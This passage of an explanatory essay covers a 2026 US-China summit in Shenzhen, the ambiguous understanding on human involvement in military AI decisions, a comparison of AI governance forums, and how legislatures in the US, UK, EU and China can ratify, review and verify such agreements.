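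Before the November summit in Shenzhen, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries would use their dialogue to share methods for testing AI. At the summit, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

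The main result was an understanding about military AI, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described in two ways. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He later said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own targets after a general had launched the attack would violate the first version but could satisfy the second. Bessent's remarks don't show which version the presidents accepted.

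| | What it has produced | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | A yearly assessment of evidence, as its task | 40 appointed experts |
| Global Dialogue | Discussion and a non-binding summary | Governments, with companies, researchers and campaign groups |
| Citizens' Track | A report, recommendations and work on a toolkit | Organisations and people who sign up |
| US-China talks | An incident channel, a dialogue and an understanding on military AI | The two governments |

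The talks with the fewest participants, such as those between Trump and Xi, could therefore have the most effect. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### How parliaments can control a promise

Voters can influence these negotiations mainly through their own legislatures. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. Presidents often avoid this vote by making an executive agreement or a non-binding political promise instead. The State Department must send Congress the text of agreements and of significant non-binding arrangements, but it doesn't have to send non-binding arrangements made under defence or intelligence powers, which could include the understanding on military AI.

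The British government must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. The House of Commons can delay ratification by voting against it, and can repeat that vote indefinitely, but the government can ratify the treaty without a vote if nobody arranges one. The European Parliament must consent to many of the EU's international agreements. In 2012 it rejected a treaty on counterfeiting by 478 votes to 39 after large public protests, although the EU and most of its member states had already signed it. China's legislature also ratifies treaties, but the Communist Party controls it, so it provides no comparable check.

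A parliament that approves an agreement also needs to know whether the other side is complying. In 2015 Congress passed a law that gave it time to review the nuclear agreement with Iran before the president could lift sanctions, and required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying. A similar law could cover any pacing agreement with China. Committees could see the inspectors' evidence in private, and could withhold money for carrying out the agreement if the president refused to share that evidence. From January, Democratic committee chairs could also call Bessent to explain what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen.

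Legislators' approval can make a country's promise more believable, though they can also slow a negotiation or reject a good agreement for partisan reasons. Suppose Beijing thinks Trump is 90% likely to keep a pacing agreement and the next president is 70% likely to. The chance that both keep it is 63%, too low for China to pace in the original example. If approval by Congress made the next president 85% likely to keep it, the chance that both do would be about 77%, which is enough. A statute would offer more assurance than a treaty. Trump took the United States out of a nuclear missile treaty with Russia in 2019 without a Senate vote, but a president would need Congress to repeal a waiting period written into law.
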